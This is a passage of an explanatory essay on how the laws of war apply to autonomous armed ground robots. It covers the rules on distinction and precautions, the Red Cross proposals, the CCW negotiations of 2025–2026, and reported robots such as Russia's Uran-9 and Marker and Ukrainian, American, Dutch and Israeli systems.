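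Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack enemy combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

The rules on precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Attackers must also refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. In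 July 2023 the US Defense Department revised its law-of-war manual to state that commanders must presume people and objects to be protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Identification in the technical sense resolves few of these questions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, gives an example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). An army uses a civilian bus to carry troops, which can make it a military objective, and then returns it to civilian service. A recogniser could label the make and model correctly during both uses, but the bus would be a lawful target only while the army was using it.

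The gap is wider for people. Suppose 100 people carry rifles through a district in one week, of whom 60 are enemy fighters and 40 are shepherds and guards taking no part in the fighting. A recogniser that detected rifles without error would identify all 100 as armed, and a robot set to fire at armed people could shoot all 40 civilians. A confidence score of 99% would not prevent this, because it would apply to the presence of a rifle, while the doubt is about whether the person carrying it is a fighter. The law also sets no percentage for acceptable doubt, so no minimum score can guarantee compliance.

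A soldier can also stop being a lawful target within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. If the robot's software cannot recognise surrender and nobody is watching, nothing in the system can cancel the attack.

Precautions also affect range and waiting time. If a drone overhead could show within ten seconds whether a distant truck was carrying soldiers or refugees, and waiting was practical, an attacker would have to use the drone. Feasibility depends partly on military circumstances, so a real danger to nearby troops can shorten the wait, but it doesn't remove the duty to verify the target.

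The rule of distinction doesn't cover the safety of the attacker's own troops. A gate that exposes 15 friendly tanks and no civilians to fire might pass a legal review and still be a disaster. Armies have to deal with that risk through rules of engagement, coordination and testing.

The legal duties fall on states and people. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states that the law does not impose obligations on machines. Whoever activates a robot with a fire-at-will setting must therefore judge in advance whether the target acquisition level required before it fires will be adequate for whatever comes into view.

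### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants two limits that go beyond existing law. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars.

Under the ban on targeting people, a firing gate could not let the robot fire at will on a "human", "person with a long object" or "armed person", however good its camera or recogniser. The ban would also rule out a detection gate that a person walking past could set off. The robot could still fire at an armed person on an operator's order, because the operator would then have selected the target.

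The proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature comes closer than anything else in the debate to naming an acquisition level, although it does not use the engineers' terms. Knowing that a target is a tracked vehicle would not be enough, because bulldozers also have tracks. Recognition would usually be enough for a tank but not for a truck, since both armies and civilians use trucks. The limit protects civilians but does not reduce friendly fire, because a friendly tank is as military by nature as an enemy one.

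The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of legal violations against civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects more generally that users of autonomous weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

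Closing and fencing off the strip a robot guards does not by itself make it safe for the robot to fire at anyone inside. The fence may fail to keep civilians out, and even a perfect fence does not help with surrender. An enemy soldier can be a lawful target when he enters the strip and put up his hands a moment later. The ICRC's case seems strong to me on this point, since it does not depend on how accurately the robot labels rifles.

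### Is existing law enough?

States broadly agree that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is sufficient. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most governments at a November 2026 conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding agreement.

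Russia and the United States have opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States has also argued that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it suggested that automated systems could give commanders better information about where civilians are and strike more accurately.

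Some officers also argue that human decisions may be too slow. In 2021 General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, questioned whether a person could make a hundred separate decisions against a swarm of drones, and whether keeping a human in the loop was necessary.

Murray's argument is strongest when the targets are drones and missiles, which arrive quickly and have nobody on board. The Red Cross limits would still allow autonomous fire at many such targets, and the American exemptions for defensive weapons cover only fire at equipment. Disagreement is sharper over autonomous fire at people, where the need for speed has to be weighed against doubts about a person's status that faster software does not remove.

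### The UN text of September 2026

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the text covers weapons and other components that, operating together, can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator.

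Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word "identifying" as one of the most debated issues of a session in 2025, when the chair's draft mentioned only selecting and engaging. The chair later restored the word, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. A sensor engineer could take "identifying" to exclude a robot that fires at "tracked vehicles", because the robot never establishes the vehicle's model.

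The chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript suggests the opposite. He says that a system remains covered if it itself chooses which objects to engage within a category or class. He distinguishes this from a group that the people planning the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. His distinction closely resembles the American one between a model of tank and a specific target group.

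He also says that the system's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function. As under the American directive, a fire-at-will setting would be enough even if it were unused. EJIL: Talk! warns that the reference to capability could cover much more in a network where one sensor finds the target, another system checks it and a third fires. A drone that supplies a robot with target positions might count as part of the weapon, and states might then have to review the drone's legality too.

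The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. For a ground robot, that could mean permission to fire at up to three tanks, in one valley, before noon. The draft also called for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and for safeguards to prevent software from significantly changing its own mission limits without human involvement. It would also have restricted use to "military objects", but the International Committee of the Red Cross complained in August 2026 that a later draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature.

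The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, and JURIST attributes the failure to opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate.

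The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, while JURIST describes them as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons yet limits which target acquisition level an army may set as its condition for autonomous fire.

### Russia's Uran-9 and Marker

Armed ground robots reached the battlefield before any such treaty. Russia tried the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. Andrei Anisimov, of a Russian defence ministry research institute, reported the results at a conference in St Petersburg in June 2018. Operators could control the robot only to about 300–500 m among low buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The sensors could pick out targets only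 to about 2 km, and the gun had delays and a failure.

This evidence is unusually good because it came from the customer's side and was embarrassing. But it concerns a remotely operated weapon, so it provides no error rate for software that chooses targets.

Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of Russia's space agency, made bolder claims for the smaller Marker robot. In January 2023 he said that it would recognise and attack American Abrams and German Leopard tanks automatically, using a catalogue of their images. That would set the condition for firing at the level of identification. At the time only Ukraine's side was due to field those tanks, so a tank's model would have been a useful sign of allegiance until Russia captured some. Rogozin later announced that Markers had arrived in Donbas, but public evidence is lacking that one has chosen and destroyed a tank by itself.

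### Armed robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian units use ground robots mainly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay mines, but some of the robots carry machine guns or explosives. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, that used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. Soldiers controlled the machines remotely.

In July 2025, according to Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, a robot carrying explosives struck a Russian position and a second one approached. The surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators held off, and a drone guided the Russians to captivity. To comply with the law on surrender, a robot set to fire at identified enemy soldiers would have needed software that could recognize the sign as an offer to surrender.

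Most accounts of armed ground robots in use come from the units that use them, often with edited video. They are reasonable evidence that the robots were there and that people operated them, but they seldom show how much the software helped to find or track a target.

### American, European and Israeli vehicles

The US Army chose a design for its Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025 but soon cancelled the programme. Smaller experiments continued elsewhere in the US forces. In 2024 Marine special forces were evaluating four-legged robots with a gun turret from Onyx Industries. The company says that the turret can detect and track people, drones and vehicles, and that an operator decides whether to fire. The Marines' evaluation confirms that the equipment existed but does not establish whether it performed as advertised.

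In 2022 the Dutch army took four armed THeMIS vehicles, made by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, to Lithuania for trials with troops. Soldiers controlled the weapons remotely. Ukraine has also received THeMIS vehicles, for evacuating casualties and clearing routes.

In 2021, Israel's army presented the Jaguar, a robot with a machine gun, for patrols along the Gaza border. It can drive itself along a route, and an operator controls the gun. That year Israel Aerospace Industries also showed the REX MKII, another armed robot for which a human decides when to fire. A company official told the Associated Press that the weapon could also be made autonomous, but that this was the user's decision and the system was not yet mature enough.

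| Robot | What the software may do alone | Who authorises fire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 | Little shown in the Syrian trials | Remote operator | Russian official's account of trials |
| Marker | Claimed: recognise and attack tanks | Claimed: software | Promoter's statements |
| Ukrainian armed robots | Varies and is rarely disclosed | Remote operator in the cases above | Units' reports and video |
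| Robot with Onyx turret | Claimed: detect and track | Operator | Company statements; Marine evaluation |
| Armed THeMIS in Lithuania | Assist with driving | Remote operator | Dutch army trials |
| Jaguar | Drive along a route | Remote operator | Israeli army and maker |

An investigator would need the robot's log to determine who authorised a shot, because fire on order and fire at will can look identical on video. The log would have to show the label and score at the moment of firing, the gate then in force, and the time of any order.
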